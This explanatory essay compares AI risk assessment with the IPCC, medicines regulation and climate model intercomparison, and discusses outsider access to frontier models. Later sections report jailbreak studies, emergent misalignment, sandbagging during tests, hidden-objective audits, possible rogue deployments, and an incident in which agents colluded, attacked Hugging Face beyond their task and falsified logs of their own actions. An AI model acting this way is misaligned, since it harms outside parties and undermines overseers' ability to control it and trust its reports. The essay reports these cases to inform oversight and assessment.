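# What AI risk assessment can borrow from climate science and global health

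## What did climate science and global health do about concentrated expertise?

AI risk assessment means establishing what harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is, and how far the available safeguards would prevent it. A company may assess a single model before releasing it, and panels of scientists assess the whole field for governments. The hardest models to assess are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies, called frontier developers, train them.

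Climate science and global health have dealt for decades with expertise concentrated in a few rich countries, and people now propose their remedies for AI. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, urged a leading AI research conference to run pilots modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body whose experts assess climate research for governments. The United Nations has since convened 40 experts as its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is a similar exercise, with more than 100 contributors, for the nations that met at Bletchley in 2023. Judging whether such borrowing makes sense requires knowing what the climate and health remedies were for and what they relied on.

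### What concentration does to an assessment

Concentrated expertise means that most of the people with the training, data, equipment and money to study a question work in a few places. A scientific assessment is a review, by appointed experts, of what research shows on a question that governments must decide. The review has the same gaps as the research it covers.

Climate researchers have measured the shortage of evidence on climate impacts in low-income countries. Callaghan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine-learning-based evidence and attribution mapping of 100,000 climate impact studies*, used a language model to find and classify studies of observed climate impacts. They estimated that about 102,000 such publications exist, with a range of roughly 65,000 to 164,000, and compared the places studied with the places where human activity has changed temperature or rainfall. Robust levels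 of evidence for impacts that might be attributable to those changes were twice as prevalent in high-income countries as in low-income ones. Climate Analytics (2021), one of the two institutes that guided the study, attributes this to a lack of papers and data from low-income countries. Counting papers would therefore make warming seem less harmful in poor countries, because fewer people have studied its effects there.

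The best-known complaint in global health was about research priorities. In 1990, the international Commission on Health Research for Development estimated that only about 5 per cent of the world's spending on health research went to the particular problems of developing countries, which bore over 90 per cent of the burden of preventable death. Diseases that rarely affected rich patients attracted few researchers, so reviewers of treatments for those diseases had few studies to draw on.

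Governments also trust an assessment less when its expertise is concentrated. O'Reilly, Vardy and colleagues (2024), in *Inside the IPCC*, followed the panel's sixth assessment for five years, attending twelve meetings of lead authors and conducting over 200 interviews. They describe broad representation among authors as essential to government approval, because governments insist on seeing their own country and region in the documents and the process. They also argue that IPCC reports drive research agendas and prompt new questions. If they are right, the choice of authors also affects what scientists study next.

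### How the IPCC makes a report

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988, and 195 states belong to it. Their delegates meet as the Panel. An elected Bureau, made up almost entirely of former IPCC authors, manages the scientific work. Three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and adaptation to it, and mitigation (limiting the warming).

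Experts nominated by governments, observer organisations and the Bureau draft an outline, and the governments on the Panel then decide whether to go ahead and agree the scope, schedule and budget. In February 2025, delegates meeting in Hangzhou agreed the outlines for the Seventh Assessment Report, which is now in preparation.

*IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025) describes how authors are usually nominated. Scientists put themselves forward, or someone else does, to a national focal point, often the environment ministry or the weather service, which sends a subset of the names to the IPCC. Observer organisations can also nominate authors. The Bureau makes the final choice, and for the current cycle the IPCC appointed 664 people from 3,771 nominees. Under its written procedures, which the IPCC (2018) publishes in full, the Bureau should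 aim for a range of scientific views, a mix of newcomers and experienced authors, gender balance and a geographical spread. At least one author, and normally two or more, should come from developing countries. Authors receive no fee.

This dependence on governments has a drawback. After disruption to the usual US federal nomination process in 2025, Tandon found one author from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, compared with eight in a count for the previous cycle. The United States still has 55 authors, second only to Britain's 59, so other routes evidently stayed open.

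Author teams then assess the literature. A chapter typically has ten to fifteen authors, with at least one coordinating lead author from the global north and one from the global south. The procedures give priority to peer-reviewed work but allow reports from governments, industry and research institutions if the team checks their quality. Blogs, broadcasts and personal communications of results do not count. Authors may use documents that are not public, but they must send copies to the IPCC's support staff. The working group's co-chairs must give these to any reviewer who asks, so reviewers should be able to see the evidence behind every finding.

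Bommasani notes that teams settle their findings through argument rather than voting. They attach standard terms for confidence and likelihood to key findings so readers can tell firm results from tentative ones. Lead authors must record scientifically valid dissenting views, even if they cannot reconcile them with the consensus.

The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* describes several rounds of review. Outside experts comment on the first draft, normally over eight weeks. These reviewers volunteer, and the IPCC accepts those with relevant expertise. Experts and governments then review the second draft, along with a first version of the Summary for Policymakers, a short document containing the main findings. Governments later comment in writing once more on the summary. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who take no part in drafting it and check that the authors consider every substantive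 comment. When the report is finished, the IPCC publishes the review comments and the authors' responses.

Finally, government delegates approve the summary line by line in a plenary session. They don't negotiate the wording of the long chapters underneath, but "accept" them, which means that governments regard them as comprehensive, objective and balanced. The summary has to agree with the chapters, and the coordinating lead authors advise on whether it does. The IPCC (2024) presents endorsement as a dialogue between the governments that will use a report and the scientists who wrote it. That is a fair description of the intention, but the stakes make the dialogue tense. *The Politics of Approval* calls the session the last chance to shape the text, and the summaries feed into ministers' speeches and international negotiations more than the full reports do.

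O'Reilly and colleagues, who observed the approval sessions, think the procedure adds authority but makes the text somewhat less clear, since delegates edit sentences until everyone accepts them. Tony Oweke, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), writes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Each assessment cycle takes five to seven years. The seventh began in July 2023, the working group reports should start to appear in mid-2028, and the IPCC expects to approve the final synthesis report by late 2029.

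### Five remedies and what each one needed

The IPCC is the most elaborate example of a balanced expert panel, which spreads authorship across countries and disciplines so that no single group of experts decides what the evidence means. By the IPCC's count, 51 per cent of the experts in the current cycle come from developing countries and countries with economies in transition, up from 44 per cent in the previous cycle. Tandon counted by place of work and got 42 per cent from the global south, which is still a record. Part of the difference is due to migration. Of the 29 authors with Indian citizenship, nine are registered with institutions in other countries.

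Joining the panel does not guarantee that a member will be heard. O'Reilly and colleagues interviewed authors who described arguing in a third language, paying for mobile data to follow long online plenaries, and a colleague who had to turn back in Frankfurt on his way to Delhi because he lacked a transit visa. The researchers observed that the final report often over-represented the views of established white men from Europe and America. This evidence suggests that balanced panels have done more for legitimacy than for equal influence.

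Capacity building means training people and funding institutions so that a country can do its own research or assessment. It addresses the shortage of experts, while balancing a panel only redistributes seats among existing ones. Climate bodies combine the two. For example, the ICTP's *Global Climate Excellence* programme placed 57 early-career scientists from developing and transition countries in support roles on the current IPCC chapters. Training takes years to produce results, and does so only if people can find data, equipment and salaries when they return home.

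Codes on authorship and partnership grew out of a complaint that is especially familiar in global health. Researchers from rich countries would collect samples or patient data in poor ones, then publish the results without the local colleagues who had made the work possible. The codes cover who should appear as an author, who helps choose the research question, and what happens to the data afterwards. Funders and journals give the codes their force because scientists need grants and publications.

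Benefit sharing gives those who supply samples or data a share of the products made from them. The standard example is a framework that World Health Organization members agreed to in 2011, under which countries share influenza virus samples in exchange for access to vaccines. Unlike the other remedies, benefit sharing is open to a country with few scientists, but the country must have something that experts elsewhere want.

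Medicines regulation combines compelled disclosure with regulatory reliance. A drug company knows more about its product than anyone else, so the law requires it to hand over its trial results before it can sell the drug. Under regulatory reliance, one country's regulator uses another's review in place of a full review of its own, so a small agency can benefit from the work of a large one. Neither practice depends on the company's goodwill, but both need a state strong enough to keep the product off the market.

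Each remedy thus had a precondition, a fact about climate or health that it needed in order to work.

| Remedy | What it corrects | Precondition |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced expert panels | A few countries' experts interpret the evidence for everyone | A public literature that any appointed expert can read and any reviewer can check |
| Capacity building | Too few trained people and institutions outside the rich countries | Long-term funding, and research materials that newly trained people can use at home |
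| Codes on authorship and partnership | Visiting researchers take the data and the credit | Funders and journals with leverage over researchers |
| Benefit sharing | Suppliers of samples or data get nothing back | Something to trade |
| Compelled disclosure with regulatory reliance | The firm alone holds the evidence about its product | A regulator with power over firms, and others willing to trust its review |

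These preconditions are easy to overlook because the institutions mostly found them already in place. O'Reilly and colleagues point out that climate scientists were publishing in journals, workshop reports and agency assessments before 1988. They lacked a forum for taking stock of that work and getting governments to consider it together, which the IPCC supplied. The IPCC did not have to create the literature, and its procedures would not have enabled it to obtain one from owners unwilling to share it.

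### Some AI terms, and four proposed differences

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and whoever holds them can run, study and alter it. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can find flaws in software or refuses dangerous requests. Third-party evaluation is testing by people who do not work for the model's developer. Some governments have set up AI safety institutes, now sometimes called security institutes, to test advanced models themselves. A host country is one where a frontier developer is based and whose laws apply to it first.

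People who doubt that the remedies will transfer point to four ways in which frontier AI differs from climate and health:

1. The expertise sits in private firms, and industry also pays for much of the research, as the Council on Foreign Relations article stresses.
2. Research depends on access to proprietary models, whose developers often keep control of key information, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.
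3. The field moves faster, so that the UN AI Panel has to report every year, and the United Nations (2026) announced its first report with a warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities.
4. Few countries host the developers, a group that Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, describes as "the handful of countries where AI is developed".

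## Is AI expertise more private than climate and health expertise?

People who call AI expertise private may mean that companies employ the experts, hold the data, or own what the experts study. Climate science and medicine have long dealt with company scientists and company data. ExxonMobil's scientists were forecasting global warming in the late 1970s, and drug companies pay for many of the trials that doctors rely on. Company ownership of the thing being studied is less familiar in those fields. Nobody owns the atmosphere, and other researchers can buy a medicine once it is on sale and test it again. Outsiders can look inside a closed AI model, whose weights stay on the developer's servers, only if the developer lets them.

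### How much of AI sits in companies

A common measure of how private AI expertise is is the share of models that companies produce. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, lists 95 "notable" models from 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, or 91.6 per cent. Universities working alone produced one, companies and universities together produced five, and other organisations produced two. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42 of the 95.

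Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, compiles the underlying list. Its staff choose models by hand, based on criteria such as advancing the state of the art, historical significance or high citation counts. These criteria probably favour companies, because beating the state of the art usually takes a lot of computing power and a university model from 2025 has had little time to collect citations. Epoch keeps adding older models, so a later edition may include a few more university models for the same year.

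The list also covers only finished models, so it leaves out much of what universities contribute to risk assessment, such as tests, methods of analysis and small models that researchers train to answer a single question. Although the 91.6 per cent figure is good evidence of who builds leading models, it is weak evidence of who can judge them. Similarly, companies bring almost every new medicine to patients, but university pharmacologists can still assess medicines.

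The careers of new PhDs are a more direct guide to where the experts are. In 2011, 42 per cent of new AI PhDs stayed in academia. By 2022 fewer than 20 per cent did, and over 70 per cent went to companies, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Since then universities have recovered some ground. Stanford HAI reports that 288 new AI PhDs joined companies in 2024, hardly more than the 280 of 2022, while the number taking academic jobs rose from 79 to 145. Among graduates who went into industry, academia or government, industry's share fell from 77 to 65 per cent. (Stanford HAI also gives a 2024 figure of 62.75 per cent, but that includes the self-employed, the unemployed and others in the total, so it isn't comparable with the 77.)

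Academia's recovery may not last. The Computing Research Association's latest figures, for the academic year 2024–25, cover PhDs in all of computing rather than AI alone. Among graduates with US doctorates whose jobs were known, 61.7 per cent went to industry and 32.2 per cent to academia. In 63 departments that have reported every year since 2020, industry's share rose from 54.8 per cent in 2024 to 61.4 per cent in 2025, close to its 2022 level.

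Both sets of PhD figures come from the same questionnaire, which the Computing Research Association sends only to departments in the United States and Canada, so they exclude everyone who trained in China, India or Europe. According to the association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, 141 of the 226 invited departments took part in 2025, compared with 157 of 314 the year before, so the response rate rose even though fewer departments answered. Because a change in who answers can look like a change in careers, the association follows a fixed group. The survey also records only first jobs, so a graduate who takes a temporary university post and joins a company two years later counts as academic.

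The gap in computing power is wider. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled data on 500 large AI computing systems. The private sector's share of their total performance rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, Epoch AI reports, while the combined share of governments and universities fell below 20 per cent. The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold each year and that of the leading public ones 1.9-fold, so the ratio between them grew by about 40 per cent a year.

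Owners report unevenly, and Epoch AI says its coverage varies by company and sector, though it considers the overall distribution broadly representative. Owners are also not the only users. Many of the machines are available through cloud services, as the researchers point out, so a university with enough money can rent time on a company's system.

University researchers can do useful work with much less. Khandelwal and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed academics about their equipment and then measured how long it would take to train existing models on it. Pythia-1B, an open research model with one billion parameters, or weights, was originally trained on 64 graphics chips in three days. The team estimated that a lab with four chips could train it in 18 days. But the largest models with published parameter counts have about a trillion, and an ordinary university lab could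 not train anything comparable.

University researchers nevertheless write most of the literature. Stanford HAI found that academia produced 68.1 per cent of AI publications in 2024 and industry 11.5 per cent. The count excludes papers with unknown author affiliations. It also covers every branch of AI, so it is a poor guide to safety research, which is a small part of the field.

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five leading AI companies and six US universities published between January 2020 and March 2025, 1,178 of which dealt with safety and reliability. Over time, company researchers concentrated more on work done before a model's release, mainly testing and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend), and less on problems that appear in use, such as bias. The study covers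 only selected institutions, so it cannot establish companies' share of all published safety research. It does suggest that companies publish least about what happens after release, where they have the most data.

By these measures, AI expertise has moved much further into companies than expertise in climate science, whose assessments draw mostly on public and academic research. The difference is one of degree, though, since roughly a third of new AI PhDs take academic jobs and many competent people work outside the companies.

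### ExxonMobil's climate forecasts

Climate science also had private experts, and one group of them, at ExxonMobil, was very good at forecasting warming. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) evaluated the forecasts that the company's scientists recorded between 1977 and 2003. They searched 32 internal documents, some of which journalists had uncovered in 2015, and 72 journal articles that company scientists wrote or co-wrote. They compared the forecasts with the temperatures that followed, and also ran a test that allows for wrong guesses about future emissions.

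Between 63 and 83 per cent of ExxonMobil's forecasts proved accurate, depending on the method of assessment. On average, the company's scientists expected warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, much the same as academic and government researchers were forecasting. Supran and his co-authors also gave the forecasts a skill score, where 100 per cent is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming that temperatures would not change. ExxonMobil's forecasts averaged about 72 per cent. The forecasts NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent.

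During the same period, the company publicly stressed how uncertain climate models were. ExxonMobil has replied that people who accuse it of having known have drawn the wrong conclusions.

If the accusation is right, Exxon did a good deal of harm to public debate but much less to the science. University and government modellers reached the same answer about the rate of warming without the company's internal documents, because they could measure the same atmosphere and apply the same physics.

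Some data that climate researchers need is private even when no company is involved. The International Energy Agency, which rich countries' governments fund, collects the most detailed international statistics on energy use, and researchers need them to calculate emissions. Our World in Data, a research publisher based in Oxford, complained in 2021 that the agency sold much of this data under licences that barred users from republishing it. Governments expected the agency to cover part of its budget from sales. The licences made it harder for others to check calculations that used the data, but researchers who could pay were able to see the numbers.

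### The Tamiflu trial reports

Medicine is a closer match for AI, because companies produce much of the evidence about their own products. *Trends in National Institutes of Health Funding for Clinical Trials Registered in ClinicalTrials.gov* (Ehrhardt, Appel and Meinert, 2015) reports that industry funded 6,550 of the 18,400 trials added to the main US registry in 2014, or about 36 per cent, down from 49 per cent in 2006. The figures are old, and because they count a small university study the same as a large company trial, they understate how much of the evidence behind new drugs comes from their makers.

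The best-known fight over such evidence concerned Tamiflu (oseltamivir), Roche's influenza drug, which governments were stockpiling in case of a pandemic. In 2006, Cochrane, an international network that reviews the evidence on medical treatments, had concluded that the drug reduced complications such as pneumonia. That conclusion relied on a 2003 article that pooled ten trials, all funded by Roche.

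In July 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out to Cochrane that only two of the ten trials had appeared in journals. Tom Jefferson, who led the review, asked the article's authors for the data, and they referred him to Roche. Roche wanted him to first sign a confidentiality agreement that would have kept its own existence secret. He refused, and the company sent extracts. In December 2009 his team published an updated review in the *BMJ*. Without the eight unpublished trials, which they left out, they no longer found good evidence that Tamiflu prevented complications. Roche promised to release the full study reports.

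The reviewers wanted the clinical study reports, the detailed accounts of trials that companies write for regulators, because a report can run to thousands of pages, while a journal article on the same trial may have ten. In 2011, the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, gave the reviewers a large batch of the reports it held, but Roche still held back the rest. The *BMJ* began a public campaign in 2012, and Roche handed over the full reports in 2013.

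Jefferson and colleagues (2014), in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in adults and children*, used 107 study reports on Tamiflu and a similar drug from GlaxoSmithKline. They found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3 and caused more nausea and vomiting. They found no reliable evidence that it reduced hospital admissions or serious complications. By then the British government had spent £424 million on its Tamiflu stockpile.

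Releasing the reports did not end the dispute. *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults* (Dobson and colleagues, 2015) analysed Roche's data on individual patients, with funding from a group that Roche supported, and found that among people who actually had influenza, those who took the drug had fewer hospital admissions. But outsiders could now argue from the trial records, which they could not do in 2009. Public funders could also pay for new trials. *Oseltamivir plus usual care versus usual care for influenza-like illness in primary care* (Butler and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of 3,266 patients in 15 countries, funded by the European Commission. Patients who took the drug recovered about a day sooner on average.

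Outsiders have much the same access to a frontier developer's internal test results as they had to the Tamiflu reports in 2009. The UN AI Panel observes in its *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, that developers largely design the methods for testing their own models' safety, and that government experts mostly receive the test data developers choose to share. The law requires some disclosures, but outsiders have no regulator's files to request, as they did in Europe for Tamiflu. The secrecy is therefore worse than in medicine, but it is the same kind of problem, and a law requiring companies to file their results could largely fix it.

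### Who controls the thing under study

The trial Butler's team ran would have no full equivalent for a closed AI model. The team needed no permission to study Tamiflu, since they could buy the same tablets that Roche sold to everyone. A customer of a closed model sends it text and gets text back, but never receives the model itself. The developer can change or withdraw the model, and other teams then cannot repeat earlier experiments.

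| Field | Who employs the experts | Who holds the data | Who controls the thing under study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Mostly universities and public agencies | Mostly public bodies, with some data under licence or in company files | Nobody |
| Medicines | Companies, universities and hospitals | The company, with copies at regulators | The company until the drug is on sale, then anyone who can obtain it |
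| Closed AI models | Mostly companies for building them, but universities publish most AI research | The developer | The developer, before and after release |
| Open-weight AI models | As for closed models | The developer, though some publish their training data | Anyone who downloads the weights |

Outsiders can estimate some facts about closed models. Epoch estimates the computing power used to train a model from the hardware its developer used or, failing that, from the model's scores on standard tests. But according to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the size of the training data or the length of training for several of their most resource-intensive models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

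Commentators at Fudan University cite the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on how much they disclose. Its average score fell from 58 to 40, but its organizers changed many of the questions between editions, so part of the fall may be due to harder marking.

Assessors may not need to see inside an AI model. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and drug trials measure what happens to patients whether or not the mechanism is known. By the same reasoning, a team that can ask a model enough questions can assess it well enough.

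Unlike a drug in a trial, an AI model might behave differently because it is being tested. The UN AI Panel warns that models may recognise when they are being tested and could then perform below their ability on tests for dangerous abilities. A developer could also instruct its model to do this. A reassuring score on an outside test would then be misleading, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

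One way to check is to study a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input. Researchers can train a simple program on these to predict, for example, whether the model is being honest. It is still uncertain how well such methods work, and the panel notes that outsiders can use them on a closed model only if its developer gives trusted evaluators deeper access.

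Drug companies control a compound during development much as frontier AI developers control a closed model. But they lose much of that control when they sell the drug, and regulators will have seen the trial results before then. A frontier developer can sell access to a closed model for years and keep the same control throughout, so in this respect AI differs in kind from climate science and medicine.

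### What open-weight models change

This conclusion holds only for closed models. Some developers publish their models' weights, so outsiders can read the models' activations without asking permission. In 2025 developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models through an interface that lets other software send requests to a model without revealing its weights. The next largest group had openly available weights and no restrictions on use. Researchers who want to know how large language models work in general therefore have plenty to study.

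Studying open-weight models is more useful for assessing frontier models when the open models trail the closed ones by less. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the gap averaged about three months, using an index that combines many capability tests. In November 2024, its researchers had estimated a lag of 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. The estimates used different methods, so they do not establish how fast the gap narrowed. Both compare publicly available models and exclude those that companies were using only internally.

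University researchers have used open models to learn about closed ones. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, looked for strings of characters that make a model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Their method calculates how each change to the string affects the model's answer, which requires the weights, so they developed it on open models. When they tried the same strings on closed models, about half of the attempts worked on OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 2 per cent on Anthropic's Claude 2. They had found a weakness in a commercial product without its maker's help, but they could not look inside either model to find out why the results differed so much.

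Universities have also supplied methods that companies can adopt. Rafailov and colleagues (2023), at Stanford, published *Direct Preference Optimization*, a way to train a model on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer, without the separate scoring model that the usual method needed. Universities also lead industry in Stanford HAI's list of the 100 most-cited AI papers, where industry's contribution fell from 19 papers in 2022 to six in 2024. That fall may partly reflect companies publishing less of what they know, and the 2024 count may change as recent papers collect more citations.

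Open-weight models have limits as a substitute. The largest need more hardware than many university groups own. Most developers publish neither the training data nor the code needed to reproduce the model, so outsiders can examine the trained model but can't repeat the training. Researchers also depend on companies continuing to release open-weight models. A finding about one model may not hold for another, as the Claude 2 result showed.

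The lag between closed and open-weight models matters most just before a release. When a developer is deciding whether to release a new frontier model, outsiders may have no open-weight model of similar ability to examine instead. If the new model is closed, they can inspect its internals only with the developer's consent, even if many qualified people work elsewhere.

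## What can outsiders learn about a model they do not own?

The developer of a closed model can let outsiders do as little as type questions into a chat window or as much as read its training records in the company's offices. Researchers call the first kind black-box access, because the tester sees only what goes into the model and what comes out. White-box access includes the weights and activations. Grey-box access falls in between, but definitions vary. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), it means seeing some of the internals and being able to fine-tune the model, or train it further on chosen examples. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which is about investigating incidents, it describes the access of a company that runs someone else's model and keeps logs of what the model did, but cannot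 see inside it.

The table below lists what an outsider receives. An API is the interface through which other software sends requests to a model.

| What the outsider gets | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat or API | How does the product respond to ordinary users and to attackers? | What could the model do without its safeguards? |
| API with safeguards off | What will the model do once it stops refusing? | Is it holding back? |
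| Fine-tuning | How does further training change its behaviour? | Why did the behaviour change? |
| Activations and weights | What happens inside the model as it answers? | How does the company use and supervise it? |
| Training data and company records | Where did a behaviour come from, and does the evidence support the developer's safety claims? | Are the records complete? |

### An example at each level

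Outsiders can find flaws in a model with only public access. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful requests, which GPT-4 nearly always refused in English, into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 79 per cent of the requests in at least one of these languages. A company that tested only in English would have missed the problem.

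A tester who finds nothing learns much less than one who finds a dangerous capability. Safeguards can hide what a model can do, and limits on the number of requests may leave too few answers for reliable statistics, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out.

Testers need a version of a model without safeguards to learn what it would do for someone who had bypassed them. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that it had given British and American government institutes several versions of its models, from unprotected to fully protected. The testers could develop an attack on the unprotected version and then see which safeguards stopped it. They found one weakness serious enough that Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards instead of patching them.

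Fine-tuning can bring out behaviour that nobody thought to ask about. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave disturbing answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did.

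The team could show that this happened but could not look inside GPT-4o to find out why. OpenAI's researchers could, and they compared the model's activations before and after the extra training. They found that a pattern linked in the original model to morally dubious characters had grown stronger. Strengthening this pattern made the model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better. Outside groups have also looked for explanations, but they had to work with open-weight models.

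The most direct comparison of access levels is Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), in which researchers trained a model to pursue an aim it would not admit to and gave four teams three days to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had only API access, failed. One exercise with four teams is limited evidence, and it does not show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because the successful teams had both.

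Outsiders can't answer some questions by testing the model, because the questions are about the company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has checked Anthropic's claims about how much AI speeds up the company's research. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey it cited was small and asked questions that were too coarse. For the August report, METR saw both the public and private versions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

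*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Nobody could have discovered this difference by questioning Claude.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model and see its outputs. It also argues for "outside-the-box" access to things like code, documentation and training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) keeps this as a separate category, since an auditor could have these records without the model's weights, or the reverse. In practice, outsiders often get neither, and the paper describes access beyond the black box as "highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion.

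Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) shortly before release. Apollo Research, a non-profit that studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model can do damage while the company is still using it internally. Many risks also depend on how well the company monitors its models, which a tester can't judge from the model alone.

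### What climate modellers share

Climate scientists face a similar problem, because their best models are also large, expensive and hard for others to run. To address it, the World Climate Research Programme began the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) in 1995. Coupled models simulate the atmosphere and the ocean together.

Modelling centres around the world first agree on common experiments for the project. In the sixth round, which supplied the IPCC's last assessment, every centre ran a control simulation with pre-industrial conditions, a simulation in which carbon dioxide rose by 1 per cent a year, another in which it quadrupled at once, and simulations of the recent past. The centres then convert their results to a common format and put them on linked servers, where anyone may download them. Finally, independent teams compare the models with one another and with observations.

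These comparisons reveal things that a single centre might miss. In the sixth round, some models warmed much more than their predecessors. *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models* (Zelinka et al., 2020) examined 27 models from that round and found that a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually produced between 1.8 and 5.6°C of warming, with ten models exceeding 4.5°C. It traced the increase mainly to clouds: as the world warmed, low clouds outside the tropics thinned or shrank more than in older models, and so reflected less sunlight. When the IPCC projected future temperatures, it also used observations and other evidence to judge how much warming was likely, rather than simply averaging the models.

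Zelinka's team did not need to run any of these models, because the modelling centres had published monthly global output for clouds, radiation and many other variables. Outsiders could use it to work out both whether a model projected unusually high warming and why. CMIP is therefore a precedent for something more modest than publishing a model's weights. A modelling centre can keep its model private and still let others check it, provided it releases enough of the output.

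Outsiders can compare the closed AI models that companies sell access to, but they can seldom explain the differences they find. Any group with API access can put the same questions to several companies' models and publish the answers. But customers see little of how a model reached its answer, as if climate scientists published a model's final temperature but not its simulated clouds. Developers keep the activations private, and OpenAI treats much of the raw reasoning its models write as intellectual property. Outsiders can't test models that a company uses only internally.

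Developers could come closer to CMIP without giving up their weights by agreeing on a set of tests, running them on each new model and depositing the full transcripts and recorded activations. Some of the material, such as answers about weapons, would be unsafe to publish. Developers might also train their models on a published test, and its scores would then mean little. These are reasons to restrict some tests to trusted readers, but they don't explain why so little of the harmless material is public.

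### Testing before release

Outsiders mostly get deeper access through private agreements. Government institutes in a few countries test models before release. In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests covered biology, hacking and software development. The institutes cautioned that they had limited time and resources.

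Private evaluators do similar work. METR's *Updates* include reports on pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR has also spent three weeks at a time attacking the systems each company uses to monitor its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), and found new weaknesses at both. It takes no payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research* page, but accepts free use of the models.

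For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without human knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). A scientific panel that relied on published research could not have reached that conclusion, because the companies had not released the models and usage data behind it.

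### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, when hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI let a small outside team investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They planned two days at OpenAI but spent six because the company invited them back twice, first to answer their questions about how it had assembled the data, and then to give them a fuller set after they pointed out gaps.

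OpenAI gave the team more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work. The transcripts included the agents' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The team could question staff and had unusually high limits for running OpenAI's models. They took no fee but used roughly $400,000 in free credits.

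Investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the automated scorer worked rather than steal the answers. In the transcripts, some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. The public could not have learned this by chatting with the models, because it happened in an internal test and one of the models was not on sale.

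OpenAI decided which period and which questions the investigation covered. Its scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal inquiry and its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI also published its own report, which the investigators did not see beforehand and did not try to confirm. The public version of the investigators' report contains thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the version for OpenAI. The investigators still state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

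Some of the limits had nothing to do with secrecy. The data missed a small fraction of the agents' activity. There was too much to read, so the team gave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the team evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions on a small scale, which full access to the logs would not have fixed.

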